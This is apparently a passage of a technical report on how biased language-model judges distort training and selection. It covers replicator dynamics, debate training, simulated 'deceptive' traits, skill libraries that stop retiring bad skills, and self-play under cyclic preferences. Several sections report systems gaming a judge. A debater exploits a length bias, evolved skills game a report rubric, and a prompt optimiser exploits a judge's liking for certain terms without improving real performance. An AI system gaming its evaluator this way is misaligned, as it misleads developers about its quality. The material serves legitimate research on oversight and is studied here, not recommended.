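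The threshold is easier to compare with measured biases on the log-odds scale. Between two aligned answers of equal quality, $a$ falls below ε when the favouritism against model 1 exceeds $\ln((1-ε)/ε)$. For an error rate of 10%, that is 2.2. Few measured biases are that large, but three of the eight judges in the medical rankings reached about that level or higher when ranking their own answers. For an error rate of 30%, the threshold is 0.85. A mild favouritism of 0.3 is enough to cross the threshold if the judge picks the misaligned answer more than about 43% of the time. Favouritism is therefore most dangerous where the judge can barely tell aligned answers from misaligned ones, which is also where developers would find the damage hardest to notice.

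### A favourite that stays aligned

Suppose ε is still 0.1, and the judge strongly prefers model 2 when both answers are aligned ($a = 0.05$) but has no preference when both are misaligned ($c = 0.5$). Model 2 gains 0.85 from alignment against an aligned rival and 0.4 against a misaligned one, so almost all its answers soon become aligned.

Giving an aligned answer instead of a misaligned one changes model 1's chance of winning by $0.4(1-q) - 0.05q$, where $q$ is the share of model 2's answers that are aligned. This is positive while model 2 still gives many misaligned answers, because an aligned answer beats those 90% of the time. It turns negative when $q$ passes 89%. If both models start with 50% aligned answers, model 1's aligned share rises to about 56% and then falls. Against a rival that is always aligned, model 1 wins 5% of comparisons with aligned answers and 10% with misaligned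 ones, so it ends up entirely misaligned.

The decline is slow. Model 1 takes about 50 units of time to fall from its peak to 10% aligned answers, compared with 11 units for the climb from 10% to 90% under a neutral judge. A developer who stopped training early might see one good model and one mediocre model, with little sign that the mediocre one was getting worse.

### A judge who always prefers the same model

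Now suppose the judge also prefers model 2 when both are misaligned, so that $a = c = 0.05$. Mattsson analyses this case, and it seems the more natural way to describe a judge who simply likes one model better.

Model 1 starts misaligned and model 2 starts aligned, and model 2 wins 90% of the time. Model 2 would win 95% if it were also misaligned, because the judge's preference, which favors model 2, decides between two misaligned answers. Training therefore shifts model 2 toward misaligned answers. Once both are misaligned, model 1 wins only 5% but would win 90% with aligned answers, so it becomes aligned. Model 2 then wins only 10% but would win 95% if aligned, so it becomes aligned too. With both aligned, model 1 wins 5% again but would win 10% if misaligned, so it becomes misaligned and the cycle repeats.

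Mattsson reports that (M,A) is globally stable when $a$ and $c$ are both below ε, which would mean that training reaches it from every mixed start. But (M,A) is unstable under the payoffs in the abstract. Near (M,A), aligned answers in model 1 become rarer at a rate of $ε-a = 0.05$, while misaligned answers in model 2 become more common at a rate of $ε-c = 0.05$. (M,A) is therefore a saddle point, attracting in one direction and repelling in another. The published result would be correct if $c$ were above ε, as in the previous example.

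The cycle goes around a state in which both gains are zero. Setting $G_2 = 0$ and $G_1 = 0$ gives

$$p^* = \frac{ε-c}{1-a-c}, \qquad q^* = \frac{1-ε-c}{1-a-c}$$

The abstract gives the same point in slightly different notation. With these numbers, the game's only equilibrium is at $p^* = 0.05/0.9 \approx 0.056$ and $q^* = 0.85/0.9 \approx 0.944$. Mattsson calls it unstable, which is not quite right.

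To see what happens nearby, write $x$ and $y$ for small departures of $p$ and $q$ from this point. To a first approximation,

$$\dot x = -(1-a-c)\,p^*(1-p^*)\,y, \qquad \dot y = (1-a-c)\,q^*(1-q^*)\,x$$

Model 1 becomes less aligned when model 2 is more aligned than at equilibrium, while model 2 becomes more aligned when model 1 is more aligned than at equilibrium. Small departures from equilibrium grow if the eigenvalues have a positive real part and shrink if they have a negative one. The eigenvalues here are $\pm i(1-a-c)\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)q^*(1-q^*)}$, or about ±0.047$i$. Their real part is zero, so small departures circle the equilibrium.

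The approximation could still hide a slow spiral, inwards or outwards. A conserved quantity rules this out:

$$H = p^*\ln p + (1-p^*)\ln(1-p) + q^*\ln q + (1-q^*)\ln(1-q)$$

Differentiating $H$ and substituting the two replicator equations gives zero, so $H$ is constant along each path and each path is a closed loop. Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, derives the same kind of quantity for every game between two populations with two strategies each. One of his examples is Richard Dawkins's "battle of the sexes", in which males are faithful or philandering and females are quick to mate or insist on a long courtship. For some payoffs, the shares of these four types also cycle forever.

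### What the average hides

Mattsson's answer is nearly right as a description of the average. The rate of change of $\ln(p/(1-p))$ is $G_1$, and this logarithm returns to its starting value over a complete loop, so $G_1$ averages zero. Since $G_1$ is linear in $q$, the average of $q$ is $q^*$. The same argument shows that $p$ averages $p^*$. Over the long run, 5.6% of model 1's answers and 94.4% of model 2's are aligned. About 89% of comparisons are between a misaligned answer from model 1 and an aligned answer from model 2.

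But the average hides bad periods for the favoured model. If both models start at 50% aligned, model 2's aligned share falls to about 30% at the lowest point of each loop. If (M,A) were stable, a developer could keep the judge's favourite and discard the other model. In a cycle, it matters when training stops. (Discarding the loser is itself a form of selection, and a later section deals with it.)

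The cycle would also be easy to miss. On the same loop, training spends about 70% of its time near (M,A), where model 1 is less than 5.6% aligned and model 2 is more than 94.4% aligned. Misaligned answers from model 2 become as rare as one in 1.4 billion before they become more common again. A simulation that ended during this period would appear to have converged.

Real training moves in discrete steps, which widen the loops. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, compare continuous training to a weight on a spring, which keeps its energy as it swings. In the continuous case, when one side's gain is the other's loss, the KL divergence between the mixed equilibrium and the current state stays constant. With discrete steps, each update lands slightly outside the loop, and the two players drift towards the extremes. Random noise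 doesn't prevent this drift. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) has a proof that, under a noisy update rule of this family, play is almost always arbitrarily close to the boundary.

The order of the updates also matters. Hofbauer proposes a version in which the two sides take turns, so the second responds to the first's new behaviour. In his simulations of the battle of the sexes, the paths under this version seemed to stay on smooth closed curves. Two models that take turns training might therefore drift less than two that update at the same time, though nobody seems to have tested this with language models and a biased judge.

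A training run that samples a few million answers would never see a behaviour with a probability of one in a billion. Once model 2's misaligned answers are that rare, training can't reinforce them, and the run would probably stop near (M,A). In practice the result might look just as Mattsson describes, but it would be fragile. If a new kind of prompt drew misaligned answers from model 2 again, the judge would reward them. (A KL penalty keeps rare behaviours alive and changes the cycle, as the section on self-play explains.)

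### Cycles in debate training

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) worried about a similar cycle. They proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, hoping that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. If so, honesty is the winning strategy at equilibrium, but they knew of no theory that guaranteed training would reach the equilibrium and stay there. In the cycle they imagined, both systems learn to be honest and to expose each other's flaws. With no lies left to expose, they lose the ability to expose them, and one of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

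As in Mattsson's cycle, a period of honesty here creates the conditions for dishonesty. But debate training could cycle even with a perfectly neutral judge, because the judge depends on the opponent to point out lies and makes more mistakes when the opponent has lost that skill. In Mattsson's game, the judge's error rate never changes, and a neutral judge produces no cycle.

The remedies differ too. Irving and colleagues suggest making each system debate opponents from earlier stages of training, some of which can still expose lies. They note that this is not guaranteed to work, and that the first version of AlphaGo, the Go program, used such a pool of opponents while later versions did without one. With a biased judge, a pool would help less, and the judge itself has to change. Even if the pool stopped the cycle, the models could only settle at the game's one equilibrium, where 94% of model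 1's answers are misaligned.

A recent experiment suggests that cycles are not inevitable. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models to play both sides of a debate about maths problems. One side, Alice, solved the problem, and the other, Bob, criticised the solution. A weaker Gemini model, which stayed the same throughout, judged whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was her share of the judge's votes and Bob's was the rest, so one side's gain was the other's loss, as in Mattsson's game.

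To look for cycles, the researchers matched versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Both improved at first, then levelled off, and the researchers saw no clear cycling. This is encouraging, but they had already cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable. They also matched only neighbouring versions, which would make a slow cycle with long pauses hard to detect.

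In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, the judge favoured long arguments. This bias depended on a player's behaviour, so Bob could exploit it. His criticisms grew longer, and he soon won on almost every problem. The team solved this by limiting criticisms to between 50 and 150 words.

### When the favouritism applies to every comparison

Mattsson's result depends on the assumption that the judge favours model 2 only when both models behave alike. When they behave differently, the aligned answer wins 90% of the time, whichever model wrote it. A judge who simply likes model 2 would presumably favour it in every comparison.

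Suppose, then, that alignment adds an amount $k$ to a model's log-odds of winning, and that favouritism adds a constant $b$ to model 1's log-odds in all four cells of the table. (A negative $b$ means that the judge favours model 2.) Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 for an aligned answer and 0 for a misaligned one. Then

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{model 1 wins})}{P(\text{model 2 wins})} = b + k(x_1 - x_2)$$

Becoming aligned raises either model's log-odds of winning by $k$, whatever $b$ is and whatever the other model does. Higher log-odds mean a higher chance of winning, so alignment is the better choice for both models, and training leads to (A,A) however strong the favouritism is.

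What favouritism changes is how much alignment gains. The table shows model 1's chances against an aligned rival when $k = 2$.

| Favouritism $b$ | Wins if aligned | Wins if misaligned | Gain from alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 11.9% | 0.381 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 4.7% | 0.222 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 1.8% | 0.101 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0.041 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.006 |

At $b = -3$ the gain has fallen from 0.381 to 0.041, so model 1 learns about nine times more slowly when its rival is aligned. It loses almost every comparison whether or not it is aligned, so the verdicts contain little information about which of its answers were better. Model 2, the favoured model, already wins 95% of the time when both models are misaligned, and becoming aligned would raise this only to 99%. Slight favouritism can make the favoured model learn a little faster, though. At $b = +1$, model 1's gain against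 an aligned rival rises to 0.462.

The training method affects the size of the slowdown. GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, which magnifies small differences when nearly all the answers lose. By Rad and colleagues' formula, model 1's learning near (A,A) would slow down about fourfold at $b = -3$, rather than ninefold. The magnification helps only if some answers in the group win. With a single verdict per answer, about two-thirds of groups of eight aligned answers from model 1 would have no winners, and the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same.

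Favouritism therefore reverses learning only when it depends on the models' behaviour. Otherwise, it slows learning. This doesn't depend on the log-odds scale. If a judge ignored the answers half the time and chose its favourite, every gain would be half as large, but none would change sign.

Against an aligned rival, model 1 gains from being misaligned only if this shifts the judge's favouritism towards it by more than $k$. In Mattsson's game with ε = 0.1, $k$ is $\ln 9$, or 2.20. The judge penalises model 1 by 2.94 when both models are aligned, but not when only model 2 is. By becoming misaligned, model 1 avoids this penalty but loses the 2.20 advantage of alignment, so its win rate rises from 5% to 10%. If the penalty applied in both cases, a misaligned model 1 would win only 0.6% of the time and would do better to stay aligned.

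This reversal requires a judge who sometimes finds misaligned answers convincing, because accidental slips alone can't produce it. Suppose the judge always means to choose model 2 when both answers are aligned, but clicks on the wrong answer 10% of the time. Model 1 then wins 10% of those comparisons, so $a$ can't fall below 0.1. More generally, if slips were the only errors and were equally common in every comparison, $a$ could never be below ε.

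It also requires that the judge's bias against model 1 not apply to those convincing answers. That could happen if the judge were reacting to how model 1 writes when it is accurate. For example, model 1 might hedge when it is right and sound confident when it is making something up, and the judge might mark down hedging. By contrast, a preference for bullet points would act like a constant as long as model 1 used them equally often in aligned and misaligned answers. Most self-preference seems to depend on ways of writing, but measurements of overall favouritism, like those in the previous section, don't show whether the favoured way of writing is more common in misaligned answers, which is what matters in this game.

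## When the judge decides which model or skill survives

Developers also use a judge's verdicts to choose which trained model to release, which version of a prompt to keep, or which stored instructions an agent should go on using. During training, constant favouritism only slows a model's learning, because everything the model writes gets the same bonus. But when the judge compares different models, the bonus can lead developers to replace a better model with a worse one.

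### The takeover condition

Suppose many copies of two models are in use, and copies that win more comparisons spread. Let $x$ be the favoured model's share of all copies and $w$ its chance of beating the other model. Against another copy of itself it wins half the time, so its overall win rate is $0.5x + w(1-x)$. The average win rate is always 0.5, since every comparison has one winner and one loser. Under replicator dynamics, the share grows in proportion to the difference:

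$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\,[0.5x + w(1-x) - 0.5] = x(1-x)(w-0.5)$$

The favoured model takes over if $w$ is above 0.5 and dies out if $w$ is below it. If the model is worse than its rival by $d$ on the log-odds scale and the judge's favouritism is $b$, then $\ln(w/(1-w)) = b - d$. So an inferior model takes over exactly when the favouritism exceeds the quality gap. With more than two models, the one with the highest sum of quality and favouritism takes over.

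A model that would win 47% of comparisons under an impartial judge is worse than its rival by 0.12 in log-odds. A judge that favours it by 0.30 raises its win rate $w$ to 54.5%. Its share then grows from 1% to half in $\ln 99/(w-0.5)$, or about 102 units of time, and reaches 99% after another 102. Under an impartial judge, its share would fall from half to 1% in about 153 units. If developers hand out copies in proportion to wins, the growth from 1% to half takes about 53 rounds.

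Developers often make a choice only once, by running a batch of comparisons and keeping the winner. With this judge, the worse model wins about 82% of batches of 100 comparisons and 99.8% of batches of 1,000, so a larger test makes the developer more confident in the wrong model. With an impartial judge, the worse model would win only about 3% of batches of 1,000.

Even the mildest favouritism in the medical rankings, 0.3, is enough to put a model that deserves 43% of wins ahead of its better rival. Each such mistake does limited harm, because it can only happen when the quality gap is smaller than the favouritism. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a study of text ranking by Brocai and Becker in which disagreements were concentrated on pairs of similar quality. But in the 2026 paper's own experiment, different judges tended to disagree with human votes on the same comparisons,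 and a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

Favouritism that doesn't depend on a model's behaviour also can't cause the same loss repeatedly. Once the favoured model has taken over, its new competitors are versions descended from it, and if the judge favours them all equally, quality again determines which one survives. Losses add up if each version can gain more favour than the last, for example by writing longer answers. Twenty replacements that each lowered quality by 0.12 would leave a model that won 8% of fair comparisons against the original.

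### Traits that look good on the test

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates a population of models selected by a test that favours particular traits. Each model is a collection of traits, which Eicher calls beliefs. A trait has a true value, which is the good or harm it does in the world, and a signal, which is its effect on the test score. Each test question activates some of the traits, and the model's score is the average signal of the activated traits. Models with higher scores get more copies in the next generation. Eicher calls a trait deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative, whether or not anything intends to deceive.

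The simplest version draws both numbers from a bell-shaped distribution with correlation ρ. In standard units,

$$\text{signal} = \rho \times \text{value} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2} \times \text{noise}$$

The simulation draws the noise once for each trait, so testing the same trait again gives the same error. The noise therefore works like favouritism. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive traits is $\frac{1}{4} - \arcsin(\rho)/2\pi$, which is 25% when ρ is 0, about 10% when ρ is 0.8, and zero when ρ is 1.

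When the correlation ρ was 0, selection raised the deceptive share to 34.7%, averaged over 50 runs, and left the average true value near zero. When ρ was 1, no deceptive traits remained and the average true value was 0.40. The final test scores were almost the same at every correlation, between about 0.39 and 0.43, so a developer who saw only the scores couldn't have told which populations were useful. Stronger selection mostly made the population settle faster. No new traits appeared, so selection could only choose among the models present at the start.

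Eicher then drew traits from three clusters. Benign traits had high value and high signals, neutral traits had low value and low signals, and deceptive traits had negative value but signals as high as those of benign traits. The final deceptive ratio was 0.318 when the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial traits and 0.553 when it supplied 50%.

The two figures in the first result measure different things, so the true increase was smaller than the apparent tripling. The 10% counts only traits from the deceptive cluster, while the 0.318 counts every trait with a positive signal and a negative value, including some from the neutral cluster. The average true value of the final population fell to zero when the deceptive cluster's share was about 30%, which made the three clusters roughly equal. This is expected because the test screens out neutral traits but can't distinguish benign traits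 from deceptive ones.

Random mutation swaps some of a model's traits for others from the pool, which gives selection new combinations to act on. Under the strongest selection, mutation raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96. But the models' true value in the world fell slightly as selection grew stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083.

Eicher compared several remedies with a baseline that had a fixed test and no mutation:

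| Change | Test score | True value | Deceptive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions aimed at common deceptive traits | no clear change | −0.060 | no reduction reported |
| Signals that track value better over time | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) | −0.044 |
| Both, together with mutation | no clear change | +0.122 | −0.087 |

Eicher treats the lower score in the second row as a drawback that would deter developers. But the signals changed in that scenario, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. Combining all three parts gave the best results, but Eicher didn't test them in pairs, so it's unclear whether all three are needed.

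The simulation contains no language models. Traits act independently, their effects add up, and every model has the same number of them. All the evaluators are alike, and Eicher chose the proportions of good and bad traits. We therefore can't predict from its figures how many harmful traits real selection would leave. But real selection, too, can raise test scores without raising true value when the test misjudges some traits.

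### Skills that an agent can't retire

Selection also happens inside a single agent. Some agents keep a library of skills, which are short notes that a language model reads before it attempts a task. The model doesn't change, so the agent improves only by adding useful notes and removing bad ones.

*Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this kind. It writes new skills after repeated failures and keeps at most 50 in use. After a skill has had at least 100 trials, the agent retires it if its pass rate is 45% or lower. On difficult Python problems, with test programs as the judge, the agent's own pass rate rose from 26% to about 58% over 100 rounds. It wrote about 152 skills and retired 89.

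The researchers also prove that performance can't fall more than a fixed margin below what the model would achieve with no skills. The proof assumes that the agent's estimate of each skill's contribution is unbiased. That assumption fails for many tasks, such as report writing, where the only available judge may be a language model that passes bad work.

In *The Blind Curator* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the same team examined what happens without that assumption. *Ratchet*'s settings show why the direction of the judge's errors matters. Let $s$ be a skill's true pass rate and $f$ the judge's false-positive rate, here the share of failures that it passes. If the judge never rejects a success, the agent sees a pass rate of

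$$s + (1-s)f$$

A skill that always fails avoids retirement once $f$ exceeds 45%, and one that passes 40% of the time avoids it once $f$ exceeds about 8%. If the judge instead mislabels successes and failures equally often, the observed rate moves towards 50% but never crosses it, so the agent can tolerate more errors. The table gives the error rate above which each skill would avoid retirement in the long run.

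| Skill's true pass rate | Errors only on failures | Errors equally often on successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 45% |
| 20% | 31% | 42% |
| 30% | 21% | 38% |
| 40% | 8% | 25% |

Beyond these limits, more trials don't help.

To isolate the effect, the researchers took a grader that follows fixed rules and corrupted its verdicts. They used a report-writing task and checked the results on code generation. When they added false passes and false failures equally, as a control, the agent kept retiring bad skills. When they added only false passes, it abruptly stopped retiring them once the false passes exceeded a threshold. They separately counted skills the agent dropped only to make room for new ones, because this turnover could otherwise have looked like the removal of bad skills.

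Retirement broke down in every domain and at every failure rate tested, except with graders that almost never passed a failure. Such a low false-positive rate may be needed because, by the arithmetic above, mediocre skills escape retirement first.

The agent's overall performance often held steady even after the library had stopped retiring bad skills. It fell only when the false passes also left the agent without the failures it needed to write new skills. In the other cases, no overall measure showed that retirement had stopped. This is a serious practical problem because developers would normally use overall performance to check whether the system was working. The researchers propose testing the judge before deployment by inserting known defects into work and counting how many it passes.

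The errors in that experiment were artificial, but skills can also come to exploit a judge's real weaknesses. In *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent's evolved skills gamed the rubric used to score reports, and an independent judge detected the problem.

*Ratchet*'s retirement rule has another weakness that a perfect judge wouldn't fix. The rule is based on how often a skill's tasks succeed, without comparing this with how often they would succeed without the skill. It would therefore keep a skill that lowered the pass rate on easy tasks from 90% to 60%, and retire one that raised the pass rate on hard tasks from 20% to 40%.

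### Prompts and programs that win for the wrong reason

Some systems keep one set of instructions instead of a library, and replace it whenever a new version scores higher. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of deciding whether to accept a new version: using the correct answers, using a language-model judge without those answers, and deciding at random.

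On multiple-choice research mathematics, the final instructions scored 36.3% when the correct answers were used to decide which changes to keep, 35.0% when the decisions were random and 23.8% when the judge decided. The judge accepted 50% of harmful changes, compared with 25% for random decisions. It was poor at mathematics and, if anything, scored right answers slightly lower than wrong ones. On factual questions, a more capable judge accepted no harmful changes but rejected many useful ones. The final instructions scored 82.5% with this judge and 87.5% with random decisions. Each method had only two or three runs, so this difference could easily be chance, though in mathematics the judge's runs did not overlap with the random ones.

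The researchers explain such failures with a simple mathematical model. A judge with no answer key works out its own answer and accepts a candidate that agrees with it. If $c$ is the chance that the judge's own answer is right, and $m$ the chance that the judge makes the same mistake as a wrong candidate, the judge ranks a right answer above a wrong one with probability $(1+c-m)/2$, counting ties as half. When $m$ exceeds $c$, the judge does worse than chance. This is most likely when the judge and the candidate learned from similar data, so a judge could favour the mistakes of a model from its own family even without preferring that model's style.

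A judge's bad choices during a search can do more damage than bad choices at the end. In *JET* (2026), a system repeatedly modifies a program that runs an AI agent, and a judge with a fixed rubric compares the saved versions. On average, the judge failed to pick the best available version in 17 of 40 rounds. Perfect final choices would have raised the average reward only from 0.697 to 0.705, but when an improved judge also guided the search, the reward reached 0.780. The fixed judge did harm mainly by leading the system to generate worse programs, so better ones were not available to choose at the end.

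Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports similar problems from months of commercial use, mainly in contract review and compliance checks. One language model rewrote another's prompts, and the system kept the versions that scored better. In one case, the judge gave higher marks to explanations that contained certain standard terms. The system exploited this behaviour-dependent favouritism without anyone pointing it out, producing a prompt that required those terms in every explanation. The model's pass rate for reasoning rose from 23% to 80%, but it got no better at finding actual defects.

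Selection rewards errors in the labels or the scoring program in the same way it rewards a judge's bias. In one case, a data error had marked some non-compliant contracts as compliant, so the system deleted correct tax rules from a prompt to agree with the labels. In another, a rewritten prompt lost its whole scoring rubric and produced unusable output. The scoring program replaced each missing score with a 3 out of 5, which happened to be closer to human ratings than the original scores, so the system chose the broken prompt.

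Wahi's team also tried to improve a judge of code quality by rewriting its instructions. Four revisions of the rubric did not raise exact agreement with the reference scores. The team then asked the judge to give its reasons before its score, without changing the rubric, and agreement rose from 43% to 52%. This is weak evidence that the change helps, because the gain amounts to five of 54 code directories and a model had written most of the reference scores. The team now lets mechanical checks overrule the language-model judge. These checks and the measured test results blocked or reversed 13 changes in about 50 rounds, including one that would have cut a pass rate from 89% to 33%.

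## Self-play under a biased preference table

In self-play, the judge can still favour one kind of answer over another, even though there is no other model to favour. This bias can change what the model learns and whether training converges.

### The table and the game

For a single prompt, the preference table $P$ has a row and a column for every answer the model could give. The entry $P(y, y')$ is the probability that the judge prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$. The two entries for each pair of different answers add to 1, and the entry for an answer compared with itself is one half. The table is too large to write out for a language model, so a judge or a preference model supplies the entries that training needs.

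Munos and colleagues designed a self-play game called Nash learning from human feedback. A KL penalty lowers each policy's score by β times its divergence from the starting model and raises its opponent's score by the same amount, so one side's gain is still the other's loss. (Munos and colleagues write τ for this weight and use β for something else.) With the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both sides play the same policy, π*.

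Against a fixed opponent, the best policy has the form given in the first section, with an answer's win rate in place of its reward. At equilibrium the opponent is π* itself, so

$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{(P\pi^*)(y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $(P\pi^*)(y)$ is the win rate of answer $y$ against answers drawn from $\pi^*$. Because $\pi^*$ appears on both sides, an algorithm usually has to approach the solution step by step. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) describes this equation as the target of every algorithm in the family.

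The equation also limits the damage a judge can do. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so training can't change the log-odds between two answers by more than 1/β. The odds can therefore change by a factor of at most 2.7 when β = 1, but by a factor of up to about 22,000 when β = 0.1, which is very little protection.

### Which favouritism cancels

Suppose the judge adds $b$ to the log-odds of every answer by a particular model. In self-play that model writes both answers, so both get the bonus and the difference between them stays the same. Favouritism that depends only on authorship therefore has no effect in self-play, however large $b$ is.

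A judge may also favour a position, such as the answer it reads first. Developers can deal with this by showing the answers in random order. If the better answer leads by $d$ in log-odds and the first position is worth $b$, the better answer's average chance of winning is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+b)}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-b)}}\right]$$

This is above one half whenever $d$ is positive, so the better answer still wins more often than not, but by a smaller margin. With $b = 1$, an answer that should win 70% of the time wins 66%. Random order also makes the two entries for each pair add to 1. As Horwitz and colleagues explain, this makes the game symmetric, so a developer can train one policy instead of two.

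A judge's bias towards a feature of the answers doesn't cancel out in self-play. If the judge favours headings and only one of the model's two answers has them, that answer wins more often than it should, whichever order the answers are shown in. Training then makes answers with headings more common.

In self-play, a self-preference based on the label "your own answer" would cancel, since both answers would carry the label. But a preference for familiar wording would still affect the comparison, because some of a model's answers are more typical of it than others.

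### Two answers

Suppose the starting model gives a better and a worse answer equally often, and an impartial judge prefers the better one 70% of the time. The actual judge's bias lowers this by $s$, to $0.7 - s$. Let $x$ be the better answer's share of what the policy writes. The win rates of the two answers are then

$$\text{better: } 0.5x + (0.7-s)(1-x), \qquad \text{worse: } (0.3+s)x + 0.5(1-x)$$

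The difference is $0.2 - s$ for every value of $x$. The log-odds of giving the better answer are therefore $(0.2-s)/\beta$, by the fixed-point equation. The last three columns of the table show how often the trained model gives the better answer.

| Bias $s$ | Judge picks the better answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 52% | 73% | over 99.99% |
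| 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 48% | 27% | under 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 45% | 12% | under 0.01% |

The tipping point is at a bias of $s = 0.2$ whatever β is, but β determines how sharply the model's behaviour changes there. With β = 0.01, the model gives the better answer 99.3% of the time at a bias of 0.15 and 0.7% of the time at a bias of 0.25. A developer who uses a small β can therefore see almost no sign in the model's behaviour that a judge is close to the tipping point.

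If the starting model already prefers one answer, its log-odds for that answer add to the total. A model that starts out giving the better answer 90% of the time, trained with β = 0.1, still gives it most of the time if the bias is below 0.42. But training lowers that share whenever the bias is above 0.2.

The tipping point corresponds to a favouritism of 0.85 on the log-odds scale. A favouritism of 0.3 would lower the judge's 70% to 63% and the model's 88% to 79%.

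### Three answers

With three answers, a bias can also create a cycle. Suppose an impartial judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, each 60% of the time. X beats both of the others, so without a penalty the equilibrium is to give X every time. Now suppose a biased judge reverses only the last pair, so that Z beats X 60% of the time. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, so the equilibrium is to give each answer one third of the time.

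The bias has to depend on the pair to create a cycle. A fixed bonus for Z would help it against Y as much as against X, so Z would go from last place to first without a cycle. For example, X might be short, Y medium and Z long, and the judge might ignore small differences in length but favor the longer response when the difference is large.

The table shows how the equilibrium changes as the bias on this one pair grows. The last column is calculated for a starting model that gives all three answers equally often.

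| X against Z | Without a penalty (X, Y, Z) | With β = 0.1 (X, Y, Z) |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 58%, 25%, 17% |
| 45–55 | 40%, 20%, 40% | 39%, 31%, 30% |
| 40–60 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 20–80 | 20%, 60%, 20% | 17%, 44%, 39% |

Without a penalty, the equilibrium changes abruptly. X keeps its 100% share until X and Z are tied at 50–50. As soon as Z has the slightest advantage, it gets almost half, although an impartial judge would rank it last. Strengthening the bias further helps Y more than Z, because Z's wins over X make X rarer and Y loses only to X. A developer who saw a model giving mostly Y would have little reason to suspect a bias in favour of Z. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the shares change gradually, but the model gives the best answer only 58% of the time even when the judge is fair.

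### How often verdicts form cycles

Judges' verdicts do sometimes form cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older models compare three models' answers to the same instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed cycles on 4% to 8% of instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo's formed cycles on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair.

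For more recent judges, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of preferences about long answers, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), which compares eight systems' summaries of 30 documents, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic on average, depending on the judge, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. Training happens prompt by prompt, so even when the average is low, there can be prompts where the model has no best answer to settle on.

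Random error explains only some of this. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) rejects, for every combination of model and dataset, the hypothesis that inconsistent preferences come from a single ranking plus independent noise. Xu and colleagues found that cycles became more common as the preference for one position grew stronger. Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than choosing one order at random. Some cycles remained even where swapping the order never changed a verdict, and collecting more verdicts would not remove these from the table.

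### Going round in circles

Without a penalty, a model trained on the cyclic table may never reach the equal mixture. Under replicator dynamics the product of the three shares stays constant, so the model moves round a closed loop. Near the centre, each loop takes about 109 units of time.

As in the two-model game, discrete steps move the model outward. A standard update rule, multiplicative weights, multiplies each answer's share by $e^{\eta a}$ and rescales the shares to add to 1. Here $a$ is the answer's win rate minus one half, and η is the step size. The average of $a$ over the policy's own answers is always zero, because a policy wins exactly half its games against itself. The KL divergence from the equal mixture to the policy then changes by

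$$\ln \sum_y \pi(y)\, e^{\eta a(y)}$$

The exponential curve bends upwards, so this is positive unless every answer has the same win rate. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that in almost all games of this kind, two learners using the rule don't stay reasonably close to the equilibrium. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* proves that learners using the noisy version end up playing pure strategies, which here would mean a model that gives only one kind of answer.

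A KL penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point at every step. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often, small departures from the mixture circle it and shrink in proportion to $e^{-\beta t}$. One loop reduces a departure to about a third of its size with β = 0.01 and to 90% with β = 0.001. In this example, the pull outweighs the outward drift only if the step size η is below $2\beta/(\beta^2 + 0.0033)$, which is about 5.8 with β = 0.01 and 0.6 with β = 0.001.

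The penalty also ends the two-model cycle described earlier. If half of each starting model's answers are aligned and β is 0.1, training settles with 44% of model 1's answers and 97% of model 2's aligned. Neither kind of answer ever becomes rarer than about one in 4,900, compared with one in 1.4 billion without the penalty.

A stable result isn't necessarily a good one. On the cyclic table, the penalty makes the model settle on giving X, Y and Z equally often, but an impartial judge would prefer a model that always gives X over this one in 57% of comparisons.

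### How strong the penalty must be

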